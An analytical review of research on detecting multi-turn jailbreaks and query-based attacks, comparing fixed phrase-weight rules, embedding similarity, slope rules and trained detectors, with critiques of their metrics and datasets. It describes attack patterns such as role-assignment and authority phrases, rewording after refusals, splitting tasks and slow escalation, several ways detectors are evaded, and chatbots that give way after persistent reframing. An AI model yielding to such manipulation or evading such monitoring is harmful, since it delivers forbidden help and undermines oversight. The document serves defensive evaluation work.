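| Attacks | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
| Unrelated pictures | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| One picture with random noise added | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Camera stills | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

With its original settings, Blacklight flagged nearly every camera. Tuning removed those false alarms, but it also lost about half of the attacks.

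In the original Blacklight experiments, a flag was at least 600 times more likely for an attack query than for a harmless one, because the harmless pictures were unrelated. If the harmless users are all cameras, a flag is equally likely for both kinds of query. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so by Bayes' rule a flag doesn't change the probability of an attack.

Lee and colleagues address this with a second check. Once their detector has found at least 15 similar pictures, it tracks the classifier's confidence, from picture to picture, in the category the classifier gave the first one. An attacker chooses each picture in light of the previous answers, so the confidence at one step tends to be related to that at the next. They expect the confidence to fluctuate at random for camera stills, so they use a standard statistical test for correlation over time to tell attacks from stills. The test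 worked perfectly on these sequences. It is less clear whether it would work as well on a camera at dusk, where each still is slightly darker than the last.

Lee and colleagues tested the original Blacklight and their own detector on a mixed stream of attack queries, ordinary pictures and camera stills. Of the ImageNet queries that each detector flagged, 42% were harmless for Blacklight and 6% for the new detector. The researchers call these figures false positive rates, but that term usually means the share of harmless queries that are flagged. Their figures are shares of the flagged queries, so they correspond to precisions of 58% and 94% respectively.

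### From pictures to messages

The basic method also works for text. A chatbot service can encode and store each message, then measure how close the next one is to those already stored. Blacklight's fingerprints originally came from text, where programmers had used them to find plagiarised source code and spam. Corll's rule for near-identical rephrasing, which compares runs of three words, is closely related. But Li, Shan and colleagues left language to future work, and Chen and colleagues noted that each new domain would need its own similarity encoder.

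Text is harder to match than images because messages are short and words cannot be rounded. Changing one value in a CIFAR-10 picture affects at most 20 of its 3,053 runs, or 0.7%, and often none after rounding. Changing one word in a 20-word message can affect 3 of its 18 three-word runs, or 17%.

Someone rewording a refused request also has more freedom than someone attacking an image classifier. A misleading image has to stay close to the original to remain a disguised version of it, and large changes make the search less efficient. A request can be reworded in any way, as long as the answer is still useful. An encoder that places sentences with the same meaning near each other would catch more of these rewordings, but it would catch harmless ones just as well, including the nurse's second and third attempts to ask about a painkiller.

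The number of attempts also differs. The image attacks took hundreds or thousands of queries, so a detector could wait for 50 of them, or erase its stored queries every night, and still make the attack very slow. The chatbot attacks on which Yan and colleagues tested their detector averaged about five turns. A detector that needs 50 earlier messages would never see enough of them, and an attacker with only five messages to send can easily wait overnight for the stored ones to be erased. Both kinds of detector also miss attacks that involve no repetition. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker who would accept any misclassified picture could expect to find one after about 13 ordinary tries, because their classifier was wrong 8% of the time. Similarly, a user who gets forbidden help at the first request leaves no sequence to detect.

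Harmless repetition is a bigger problem in conversations than with images. An operator could probably identify and exempt the security camera, but anyone may reword a question after a poor answer or a mistaken refusal. The second check of Lee and colleagues offers little help, because it separates attackers from cameras by whether they react to the answers, and everyone in a conversation does. The nurse, for example, responds to the chatbot's refusal by adding that she is asking on behalf of a patient.

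Two strangers seldom photograph the same thing from the same angle, so a close match between images from two accounts suggests that one person is using both. Similar wording is weaker evidence, because many strangers ask a chatbot the same question in nearly the same words, especially if it is a common medical question or a homework question. A chatbot company would need other evidence that two accounts belong to the same person, such as shared payment details, before combining their messages or acting against either account.

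Even the mild response of returning the earlier answer works less well for text. The earlier answer is usually still correct for a similar picture, but the nurse would get the same mistaken refusal however carefully she had reworded her question.

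## Experiments with fixed rules for repetition and rising scores

A service that responds to repetition in conversations needs settings for how similar two messages must be, how many similar messages matter and how heavily they count. The simplest approach is to fix those numbers in advance and apply the same arithmetic to every session. Corll's formula does this for a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the model and receives the conversation so far with every request. The proxy searches the user's messages for suspicious phrases, which takes microseconds. Asking another language model to judge each request would add 100 to 500 milliseconds, and an attacker might manipulate that model as well.

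### From phrases to a session score

The proxy looks for four types of phrase, each with its own weight.

| What the phrase does | Weight |
|---|---|
| Gives the model a new, unrestricted role | 0.5 |
| Asks the model to store something for a later message | 0.4 |
| Claims that someone in authority has given permission | 0.3 |
| Tests whether the model would bend its rules | 0.3 |

A message's score is the sum of the weights of the types it contains, up to a maximum of 1. The session score adds five parts:

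- the highest message score
- 0.45 × the share of messages that contain a match
- 0.15 × (the number of different types − 1), or zero if there are no matches
- 0.2 if the scores rise strictly over at least the last three messages
- 0.7 if at least three consecutive pairs of messages are near-identical

The total cannot exceed 1, and the proxy blocks the request if it reaches 0.7.

In one of Corll's examples, four user messages score 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5. The formula starts with the highest score, 0.5, then adds 0.225 because half of the messages match and 0.15 because they contain two types of phrase. The formula's two bonuses don't apply here, so the total is 0.875 and the proxy blocks the request. The weighted average that the formula replaces would have given 0.23.

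If a session contains only one type of phrase and receives no bonus, its outcome depends on the share of messages that match. A phrase that assigns a new role must appear in at least 44% of messages for the session to reach 0.7. A phrase with a weight of 0.3 must appear in at least 89%, which means every message in any session of fewer than nine messages.

The formula is therefore strictest at the start of a conversation. The proxy begins scoring at the second user message, and if one of the first two messages assigns a role, the total is already 0.5 + 0.225 = 0.725. If there had been a third message with no further match, the total would have been 0.65, which passes.

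### When two messages count as the same

The repetition bonus depends on the Jaccard similarity between messages, which is the number of trigrams (runs of three consecutive words) they share divided by the number of distinct trigrams across both. For example, if two 22-word messages with 20 trigrams each differ by one word in the middle, they share 17 of 23 distinct trigrams, a similarity of 0.74.

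Changing two words that are well apart lowers the similarity to 14/26, or 0.54, which still counts as near-identical. A third change lowers it to 11/29, or 0.38, which is too low to count. In general, the similarity stays above 0.5 only if the message has more than nine trigrams for each changed word.

Adding words at the end has less effect. If the nurse repeats a 22-word question and adds "I am asking on behalf of one of my patients", the two messages share all 20 of the original trigrams out of 30 distinct ones, so their similarity is 0.67. The rule therefore counts the second message as a repetition even though it adds an explanation.

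A fully reworded question scores close to zero. "How much paracetamol can an adult take in one day before it becomes dangerous" and "What is the highest daily dose of paracetamol that is safe for a grown person" mean much the same thing, but they share only one word and no trigrams.

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that an encoder produces, can be used to catch such rewordings. A program compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses this measure in deciding which of several models should answer a request. A rule matches when the request is close enough to any one of a set of reference texts. The software can also compare runs of three characters, which tolerates typing errors but not a change of vocabulary.

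But an embedding also places different questions about the same subject close together. If the nurse gets her answer and then asks whether the patient can also take ibuprofen, her new question may be nearly as close to the old one as a rewording would be.

Jin (2026), in *HoneyRoute*, ran into this difficulty when trying to link reworded attacks to their source. The test used 30 attack campaigns, each with six reworded versions, and a program had to decide from the embeddings which pairs of messages belonged together. Only 10.2% of the links it made were correct, and it found 28.9% of the true ones. Jin explains that campaigns in the same field were almost paraphrases of one another. When the program instead had to pick the most likely source of one message from all 30 campaigns, it was right 48.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% by chance. The embeddings contained useful information, but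 not enough to decide whether two requests were the same. All the messages were attacks, so the test does not measure how often harmless follow-up questions would match.

Neither measure helps when someone splits a task into separate questions. Sun et al. (2026), who built a detector called TwinGate for such cases, note that these questions have almost no embedding similarity.

### The test on 10,654 conversations

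Corll found no public collection of real multi-message attacks of the kind he wanted to detect, so Corll assembled most of the attacks. Corll extracted 5,529 sentences of the formula's own four types from 82,000 single adversarial prompts, then distributed them over invented conversations. The table breaks down the results by how Corll obtained the sessions. The figures for the three kinds of assembled attack are derived from Corll's description of the misses.

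| Sessions | Number | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks written by hand | 9 | 9 |
| Assembled attacks, one type of phrase | 179 | 140 |
| Assembled attacks, several types of phrase | 300 | 300 |
| Assembled attacks, rising after a harmless opening | 100 | 85 |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 10,000 | 121 |
| Harmless sessions with one suspicious message | 60 | 0 |
| Harmless sessions written by hand | 6 | 0 |

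These counts give an overall recall of 90.8% and a false positive rate of 1.20%. More than half of the attacks combined several types of phrase, and the formula caught all of them. The 39 missed attacks with a single type of phrase used only phrases with a weight of 0.3 and did not repeat them in enough messages. In the other 15 missed attacks, the harmless opening messages lowered the share of matches.

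The 121 false alarms came from role-play ("you are now in character as..."), discussions of what AI systems can do, and stories with authority figures. Corll blames the phrase lists, not the formula, but the formula also contributes. A four-message conversation scores 0.61 and passes if one message contains a role-play phrase, but scores 0.725 and is blocked if two do. The second match is often the same mistake as the first, yet the formula counts it as further evidence.

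A possible remedy is to subtract points for innocent context. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes a set of fixed-weight phrase rules, some of which lower the score if a message appears to discuss jailbreaks for analysis, teaching or defence. Role-play and fiction would need similar rules. Attackers could imitate any of these contexts, so each such rule could let some attacks through.

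The actual false alarm rate could also be higher than 1.20%, because the real conversations all had at least three user messages and Corll reports one verdict for each conversation. The result does not measure how many of these users a live proxy would have blocked at their second message, when a single role-play phrase is enough to trigger a block.

### The jump near 0.4

Corll chose the 0.45 multiplier for the share of matching messages by trying values from 0.15 to 0.65. Raising the multiplier from 0.375 to 0.400 increased recall from 77.4% to 89.8%, or about 73 more attacks detected, while the false positive rate rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. Corll calls this a phase transition and attributes it to sessions in which every message contains a phrase with a weight of 0.3. Such a session scores 0.3 plus the multiplier, so it reaches the threshold of 0.7 when the multiplier is 0.4.

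The jump is so steep because Corll assembled the attacks in a way that gave many of them the same score. Real attackers would mix suspicious and ordinary messages in different proportions, so recall would probably rise more gradually, and the best multiplier could be quite different. On the assembled attacks, higher multipliers give higher recall. At 0.6, recall is 95.9% and the false positive rate is 1.51%.

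It is also doubtful whether the test was independent of the tuning. Corll describes the 10,654 conversations as a separate 20% of the data, held back until the settings were final. But the conversations in Corll's list of sources also add up to 10,654, and the chart of the tuning results shows the same 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless sessions. If Corll tuned and tested on the same conversations, the reported results are too favourable.

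The formula failed most clearly on attacks written by other researchers. Corll tested it on two collections of conversations, one in which innocuous language moves gradually toward a harmful request and another that includes social engineering, and it caught none of the attacks. Corll leaves both collections out of the main results because phrase matching cannot follow a change of topic. That is a reasonable limit for a phrase detector, but the 90.8% figure therefore does not apply to the slow escalation that a rule for rising scores might seem designed to catch.

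### Two bonuses without a test of their own

Corll says four strategies produced the assembled attacks but lists only three, which account for all 579. None consists of sending near copies of one message. Some of the nine handwritten attacks do use repetition, but each has only three or four user messages, and the rule needs at least four. The test therefore does not usefully measure how many attacks that use repetition the rule would catch.

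Corll's data offer slightly more evidence about false alarms. Corll attributes all 121 false alarms to phrases. If that is right, repetition caused none in 10,000 real conversations, and the true rate of false alarms from repetition in similar conversations is probably below 3 in 10,000. Suppose the rate is 3 in 10,000, one session in a thousand is harmful, and a session should be blocked only if it is at least as likely to be harmful as not. The bonus for repetition would then be justified only if at least about 30% of harmful sessions contained the run of copies that triggers it. Corll's data cannot show whether they do.

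Corll describes the repetition bonus as "near-threshold", but it equals the threshold, so it can block a session by itself. Suppose a teacher sends four messages, each with the same 60 words of marking instructions above a different pupil's 15-word answer. Any two of her messages share about 58 of their 88 distinct trigrams, a similarity of 0.66, so the proxy would block the fourth message.

Corll justifies the size of the bonus by citing Yang and colleagues' finding about retries, but that finding does not show how often harmless users repeat themselves.

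Every session that earns the bonus for rising scores is blocked. Corll calls the bonus insufficient on its own to cause a block, but it never occurs on its own. For three scores to rise strictly, at least the last two messages must match, and they must contain different types of phrase. With the four weights above, the highest score is then at least 0.4 and the bonus for different types is at least 0.15. Adding the 0.2 bonus for rising scores brings the total to at least 0.75, which is enough for a block even before the formula counts the share of matching messages.

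The bonus makes no difference in most short sessions. Without it, the same minimum case still reaches 0.7 if the session has six messages or fewer, because two matches then make up a large enough share of the session. It also follows that the 15 missed attacks in the rising group never received the bonus, although Corll built them to escalate. Corll does not report results with either bonus removed, or with a simpler rule such as using only the highest message score.

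### One series of scores for each harm

Corll's categories describe how a user tries to manipulate the model, not what the user wants from it. A request about explosives and a request about a former partner's messages get the same score if they contain the same phrase. A system needs a separate series of scores for each kind of harm to detect whether a conversation is becoming more dangerous in a particular way.

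A total can hide such a rise. In this invented session, a user who began with insults turns to weapons.

| Message | Weapons | Harassment | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The usual measure of a rise is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores:

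slope = Σ (t − t̄)(x_t − x̄) / Σ (t − t̄)²

Here t is the message number, x_t is the score of that message, and t̄ and x̄ are their averages. For weapons, the numerator is 1.0 and the denominator is 10, so the score rises by 0.10 per message. The slope of the total is zero and the slope of the highest score is −0.015, so tracking either one does not help.

Separate series also create more chances for error. If a detector tracks 13 categories and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm in a harmless session, about 12% of harmless sessions will trigger at least one. Overlapping categories can also split a single escalation, so a conversation that moves from violence to graphic violence may show only a modest rise under each label. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, merges OpenAI's moderation labels into five classes (harassment, hate, self-harm, sex and violence)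 because many of the original labels differ only in severity.

Merging labels has a drawback if they differ in quality. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) used OpenAI's scores to grade suicide risk and found that the general self-harm score separated the levels of severity best. The score for suicidal intent followed the same trend with more noise, and the score for self-harm instructions barely distinguished the levels. A rise in the instructions score could still matter to a service that wants to stop people from obtaining instructions, but it would be a poor indicator of how much danger the person is in.

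A slope also misses a conversation in which the risk is already high and stays there. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025) presents a detector of emotional harm that tracks several components of risk and calculates two measures from them. One compares the direction in which the chatbot's replies are moving with a direction learned from harmful dialogues, and the other is the level of risk. A developer who tracks harm by category similarly needs both the slope and the level.

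Some evidence suggests that risks of the same kind cluster in time. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) tracked separate risk factors for psychological harm across 6,237 chatbot replies in 705 conversations. Once a factor had appeared, it was more likely than usual to appear in the next reply, and different factors tended to appear together. This supports keeping a separate history for each factor, but it also means that successive detections are not independent evidence.

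These works grade suicide risk or judge what the chatbot wrote. They do not test whether a rising score for one kind of harm identifies users who want forbidden help. Some classifiers do not produce the separate scores that such a test needs. The classifier in *FlexGuard* (2026) names one or more of six kinds of harm but gives the message a single risk score from 0 to 100, so a message about both violence and fraud cannot get a different score for each.

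### A test of the slope

Jin comes closer to such a test. HoneyRoute is a gateway that sends suspected attackers to a decoy model. It gives each message a separate score for each of seven kinds of attack, including malicious code and theft of sensitive information. It then divides each score by the threshold for that kind and keeps the highest result, which Jin calls the margin. If the margin is 1 or more, HoneyRoute sends the message to the decoy. The session tracker follows only the margin, so it could overlook the weapons user in the example above.

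Jin had a language model write 14 attacks that escalate over three to five messages and 30 harmless conversations. Flagging any conversation with a margin of at least 1 caught every attack but also 73% of the harmless conversations. A rule that accumulated suspicion wrongly flagged 97%. Jin then flagged only conversations with a slope of at least 0.05 and a final margin of at least 1.1. This rule caught all 14 attacks and wrongly flagged two harmless conversations (6.7%). The average margin climbed from 0.94 to 1.51 in the attacks and stayed between 0.92 and 0.99 in the harmless conversations.

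Jin concludes that the trend in scores, rather than their level, separates attacks from harmless sessions. But the harmless sessions scored just below the threshold of 1, which put the level rule at a disadvantage. When Jin raised the threshold to 1.2 for a second set of scripts, false flags among the calibration sessions fell from 65% to 15%, and the rule still caught every attack. Much of the slope rule's success may therefore come from its stricter final margin. A fair comparison would use the same final margin with and without the slope, but Jin does not report one.

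Jin tested the slope rule on the same 44 scripts used to choose its thresholds, but did not use the second set, of 35 attacks and 25 harmless sessions, for calibration. On that second set, the slope rule and the line at 1.2 together caught every attack and wrongly flagged two harmless sessions, or 8%. With only 25 harmless sessions, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 26%. The result also does not show how many attacks the slope rule caught that the line at 1.2 would have missed.

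The original threshold of 1 caught all four human-written attack scripts at their first message, so using the slope made no difference. Jin also told a model to evade the detector by escalating slowly, alternating between bold and mild messages, or inserting harmless interludes. The combined rule caught 42 of these 43 attacks. In the one it missed, even the harmful request scored below the threshold. These results suggest that the detector mostly responds to the content of the final request, which is useful for catching attacks but is weak support for measuring how scores change over a conversation.

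Results from Ma and colleagues also suggest that order matters less than content. Their system includes a language model that checks the conversation history for signs of escalation. When they shuffled the history before that model read it, the share of successful attacks rose from 0.7% to 1.3% with one chatbot and from 0.8% to 1.2% with another. Keeping the history in order therefore helped, but almost all attacks still failed when it was shuffled.

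Ma and colleagues' separate penalty for three totals that do not fall is harder to judge because they did not test the system without it, as they did for several other parts. They measured mistaken refusals on single prompts, where a penalty that needs three messages cannot apply. Its effect on harmless conversations is therefore unknown, although a harmless conversation with steady scores meets its condition.

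### Keeping only the highest score

Liu and colleagues' model-selection software handles conversation history with a much simpler rule. It stores examples of typical jailbreak messages and harmless ones. A message's score is its greatest embedding similarity to any stored jailbreak minus its greatest similarity to any harmless example. If the operator turns on the history setting, the software scores every user message in the conversation and keeps the highest score. The rule fires if that score is at least 0.10, a default threshold that the operator can change.

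This is like Corll's formula with only the first term. The difference is easiest to see when both rules use the same message scores, here from Corll's scale.

| Scores of four messages | Highest score | Corll's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The highest score is the same whether a suspicious message comes first or last, and whether the user sends it once or four times. Corll's total depends on the number of matches, but their order affects it only if the scores rise strictly at the end.

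Liu and colleagues say they designed the rule for "boiling frog" attacks, in which each message may score below the threshold but at least one escalates. But the rule cannot fire if every message is below the threshold, because the highest score is then below it too. A session that scores 0.02, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09 passes no matter how long it continues at that level. Once a message crosses the threshold, the rule continues to fire even if the next message is innocent, whereas a check of the latest message alone would treat the session as safe again.

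The rule also keeps firing after a mistake. If one harmless message resembles a stored jailbreak, it counts against the user for as long as it remains in the history, and each new message is another chance for such a match. How much this affects the user depends on the operator, because the software can block the request or send it to a safer model. The documentation for vLLM Semantic Router includes a sample rule with the history setting on and a threshold of 0.8 for a combined detection method.

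vLLM Semantic Router's *research* (2026), posted on the project's issue tracker in July 2026, proposes research on risk that builds up over a session or across one caller's requests. According to the proposal, the software already collected session statistics but had "no production cumulative-risk accumulator".

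## Experiments with detectors trained on whole conversations

A developer who writes a fixed rule decides what to count and how much weight to give it. A trained detector instead gets its weights from thousands of conversations, each labelled as an attack or as harmless. A training program adjusts the weights until the detector's output matches the labels as closely as possible. The detector can then pick up patterns that nobody thought to write down, but it can also pick up accidental patterns created by how researchers gathered the examples. The most troublesome of these is the length of the conversations.

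### Reading messages in order

In most of these detectors, an encoder converts each message into a vector (a list of numbers), and a second network takes the vectors in order and calculates the probability of an attack.

In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used a recurrent network for the second part. It keeps a running summary of the conversation, called a state, and updates it after each user message:

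h_t = (1 − z_t) × h_(t−1) + z_t × c_t

h_t is the state after message t, c_t is a candidate for the new state, and z_t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state to replace. The network calculates z_t from each message and the previous state, so it can learn to retain a suspicious request through several lines of small talk. If z_t were always 0.3, a message's contribution would shrink to 17% of its original size after five more messages. CUSUM, by contrast, subtracts the same allowance every time. The final classifier receives both the state and the newest message's vector, so that a harmless history does not obscure a blatant request.

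Albrethsen and colleagues trained the detector on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious, and tested it on 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations. They report an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for two openly available classifiers, Llama Prompt Guard 2 and Granite Guardian. F1 combines recall and precision in one number:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false flags + missed attacks)

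A company choosing a detector would need to know both how many attacks it catches and how many harmless conversations it wrongly flags. On this test set, a score of 0.84 could describe a detector that catches every attack but wrongly flags 80 harmless conversations (10%), or one that catches 72% of attacks and flags no harmless conversations.

The detector adds less than 20 milliseconds per message on an inexpensive graphics processor, because it has to encode only the newest message.

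### A detector with two levels

Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler built a detector that keeps a separate vector for each turn, whereas a recurrent network has to compress the whole preceding conversation into one state. The detector's first level encodes each turn on its own, with a marker for whether the user or the chatbot wrote it. This produces a summary vector of 768 numbers for the turn and a vector for each token.

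The second level uses attention, which calculates how relevant each item is to another and then mixes their vectors in those proportions. Self-attention compares the turn summaries with one another, which can connect a request to one the chatbot refused several turns earlier. Cross-attention uses the individual tokens, so the detector can pick up on a particular word or phrase. The second level then gives the conversation a probability, and the detector flags it at 0.5 or above.

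Splitting the work this way greatly reduces computation. Comparing every token with every other in a conversation of 24 turns with 256 tokens each would take about 37.7 million comparisons per layer, while encoding the turns separately takes about 1.6 million. In exchange, the detector cuts each turn to 256 tokens and keeps only the latest 24 turns, so a user can remove an early refusal from the detector's input by continuing the conversation for long enough.

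The training set contained 98,626 conversations, of which 48,339 were jailbreaks. In about half of the jailbreaks, the user gave a respectable purpose for the request, such as journalism or history. In another 14,825, the user's requests escalated. In 4,657, just under 10% of the jailbreaks, the user kept trying after a refusal ("refusal persistence").

Hu and colleagues tested the detector and several general language models on 14,038 other conversations. Each conversation counts as one case.

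| Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained two-level detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reading the last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |

A detector with a 278-million-parameter encoder therefore did better than a far larger general model, at least on this test. But the detector had a large advantage, because it had trained on tens of thousands of similar attacks and 3,211 of the 5,856 test attacks were synthetic conversations made for the benchmark. The researchers removed test conversations that shared an exact opening or ending with a training conversation, which prevented memorised answers but left the same styles of attack in both sets.

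The false positive rate, about 230 wrongly flagged conversations out of 8,182, is also an average over easy and difficult cases. Of these conversations, 1,246 were synthetic ones meant to be difficult, including harmless discussions of security testing. If every false alarm fell in that group, the rate there would be 18.5%. The paper has no breakdown by source, so the rate for people like the nurse could be anywhere up to several times the average.

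### What comparing turns adds

To find out which parts of the second level mattered, Hu and colleagues trained versions without them.

| Second level | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the turn vectors | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Cross-attention only | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Self-attention only | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Both kinds of attention | 92.1% | 2.8% |

Comparing turns with one another accounts for most of the improvement in recall. But a detector that uses only this comparison has a false alarm rate of 5.08%, compared with 2.82% for the full detector. Hu and colleagues explain that it also flags harmless instructional conversations, because they proceed step by step as attacks do. The nurse and the man who wants to read his former girlfriend's messages present the same problem.

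The plain average ignores the order of the turns but caught three quarters of the attacks. Much of the evidence must therefore be in what people wrote and what the chatbot answered, as Ma and colleagues' experiment with shuffled histories also suggested.

### Labels for attempts and labels for successes

A conversation in the training set counts as a jailbreak only if the manipulation worked, so a failed attempt counts as safe. If a man asks four times how to read his former girlfriend's messages, his conversation counts as safe if the chatbot refuses every time, but as a jailbreak if it gives in after the fourth request.

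The 4,657 examples of refusal persistence also all end with the chatbot complying. A detector trained this way might learn to treat a run of firm refusals as a sign of safety. Whether that happened depends on how many refused attackers are among the safe conversations, which Hu and colleagues don't report.

When in use, the detector reduces the problem by judging the conversation only up to the user's latest message, leaving out the chatbot's last reply. If an attack succeeds only in that reply, the detector cannot look for the forbidden answer and has to predict success from the user's messages and the earlier replies.

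The 92.1% figure is not direct evidence about users who keep asking after a refusal, even though the detector trained on thousands of them. The appendix lists 14 sources of attacks in the test data, none of which consists of refusal persistence, and the paper doesn't report recall for each source. Hu and colleagues also follow each outside collection's own definition of a jailbreak, so two test conversations in which the chatbot refused every request could have opposite labels.

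The better label depends on what the detector is for. A filter that only has to stop forbidden answers can treat a refused attack as safe. A system that becomes stricter after suspicious behaviour has to recognise the attempt, because it should ideally become stricter before the chatbot gives a forbidden answer.

### Topic drift, disclosures and fading refusals

Mishra and colleagues began with three measures that a person can interpret and then trained a network to combine them.

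Drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the purpose stated at the start of the session and a summary of the conversation so far. It rises as the conversation moves away from its original subject.

Accumulated disclosures are facts that the chatbot has revealed about each person, organisation or place. A program extracts names from the replies and records which details the chatbot has revealed, such as someone's employer, location or daily schedule, giving more sensitive details higher weights. It also squares the known share of the profile, so the measure grows slowly at first and steeply as the profile nears completion.

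To measure whether refusals are fading, the program scores each of the last six replies as 1 if it contains a refusal or a hedge and 0 otherwise, then fits a straight line to the scores. A downward slope counts as a sign of risk.

For refusal persistence, this slope is zero whether the chatbot refuses six times in a row or never refuses. If it refuses three times and then answers three times, the slope is −0.26 and the measured risk goes up. That increase is appropriate if the user got past the refusals by persisting, but not if the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless question and then corrected its mistake.

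The program detects refusals by keywords. Mishra and colleagues compared this method with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on 200 samples, and the two agreed on 11.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.00, below the 0.7 they had required to treat the two as interchangeable. They kept the keyword method anyway because other researchers can easily reproduce it.

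The check was odd because Llama Guard detects unsafe text, not refusals. Very low agreement and a kappa of zero would also result if one of the two methods gave every sample the same label. The check therefore does not show how many refusals the keywords miss, but the measure remains unvalidated.

### From fixed weights to a trained network

The fixed-weight version adds the three measures with weights of 0.35 for drift, 0.45 for disclosures and 0.20 for fading refusals. CRA-Net, the trained version, is a small recurrent network with about 52,000 parameters. It receives the three measures for every turn along with five other numbers, including the length of the reply and the score from an ordinary message classifier.

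Mishra and colleagues compared the two mainly by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful session above a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score harmless sessions above harmful ones. AUROC does not depend on the base rate or any threshold, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms if its threshold is badly chosen.

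The researchers ran the test on 240 sessions from CRA-Bench, their collection of harmful sessions and harmless twins. A program had built the sessions from a limited set of sentence templates, so the researchers repeated the test after a language model had reworded the templates. The table gives the share of harmless twins flagged at a threshold chosen to catch 90% of harmful sessions in a separate validation set.

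| Detector | AUROC, original | Twins flagged | AUROC, reworded | Twins flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 0.598 | 66.7% | 0.569 | 72.5% |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.8% | 0.829 | 42.5% |
| CRA-Net, adjusted | 0.919 | 29.2% | 0.919 | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole transcript | 1.000 | 0% | 1.000 | 0% |

The fixed weights performed little better than guessing. CRA-Net seemed almost perfect until the wording changed, when it flagged more than two fifths of the harmless twins, evidently because it had learned some of the templates. The adjusted version adds a training step that discourages the network from storing the type of attack, and this made its ranking equally good with either wording.

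GPT-4o-mini, a general model with no training on the benchmark, made no mistakes, which means that the harmful and harmless sessions were easy to tell apart from their text. Mishra and colleagues consider the model too slow and costly to run on every session, and it gives no warning before the session ends.

A harder test left one type of attack out of training. After training on the other two types in the original wording, CRA-Net scored an AUROC of 0.447 on forbidden tasks split into parts and 0.000 on sessions that piece together private information. The score of 0.000 means that it rated every harmless session as riskier than every harmful one. The harmless twins were about famous people such as Marie Curie, and the name-recognition program found more names in them than in the sessions about invented targets.

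The exception was what Mishra and colleagues call behavioural conditioning, in which the user keeps reframing a restricted request while the chatbot gradually gives way. CRA-Net had not been trained on this type of attack, but still separated it perfectly from the harmless twins, and with an AUROC of 0.914 after the rewording. This is the study's best result on persistence, and it suggests that a detector can learn the pattern of fading refusals from one kind of attack and use it to recognise another. However, these attacks also came from templates and again ended with the chatbot complying, and the adjusted version of CRA-Net scored only 0.477 on the reworded ones.

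### When counting messages is enough

Differences in conversation length can make test results on CoSafe, a public collection of attack conversations, very misleading. In the version that Mishra and colleagues used, all 750 gradual attacks have three user turns and all 1,050 comparison conversations have one. A program that only counts the user's messages therefore reaches an AUROC of 1.000. The fixed-weight score, which did poorly on CRA-Bench, reached 0.9999. GPT-4o-mini, which judged the text, reached only 0.659, probably because many of the comparison conversations are also attacks, made directly in a single message.

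Mishra and colleagues recognised the problem and did not base their main claims on these results. When they then compared the same 750 attacks with 132 harmless chats that also had three user turns, the AUROC of the fixed-weight score fell from 0.9999 to 0.083. Ordinary users had changed the subject more than the attackers had, so their drift scores were higher.

Differences in length are common in this research, and they do not always point the same way.

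| Collection | Attacks | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| CoSafe | 3 user turns | Direct attacks, 1 user turn |
| DeepContext test set | Median of 7 turns | Harmless conversations, median of 4 turns |
| PsychoPass | Successful attacks, 3.3 exchanges on average | Failed attacks, always 8 exchanges |
| CRA-Bench | 8 user turns | Harmless twins, 8 user turns |

*PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, treats each message as a point in space and the conversation as a path through those points. It then measures features such as the length of the path and how often it doubles back. Ozmen and Majumdar had one language model carry out 7,525 attacks on four target models, one of which was a copy of the attacker, with a limit of eight exchanges (a user message and a reply) per attack. They then trained simple classifiers to tell the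 69.6% of attacks that succeeded from those that failed.

The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991, but mostly because of the rule for ending an attack. Attacks stopped as soon as they succeeded, while failed ones always ran for all eight exchanges. Removing the number of exchanges from the classifiers' input made almost no difference, because the length of the path, which grows with every message, gave the same information.

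Ozmen and Majumdar next kept only attacks that had reached six exchanges and cut each one to its first six. The AUROC dropped to between 0.653 and 0.700, depending on the encoder and the classifier. Whether the encoder represented the meaning of a message or only its words made no reliable difference.

To estimate how much of the original result was due to length, they assumed that the scores follow normal distributions and that length and shape contribute independently. An AUROC then corresponds to a distance d between the average scores of the two groups, in units of their spread:

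AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 gives a distance of 3.35, and 0.700 gives 0.74. Squared distances add up under these assumptions, so shape accounts for about 5% of the total squared distance (0.74² / 3.35²) and length for the other 95%. This split is rough because the two figures come from different sets of conversations. Cutting every conversation to six exchanges kept nearly all the failures but only the slow successes, about 640 of roughly 5,240.

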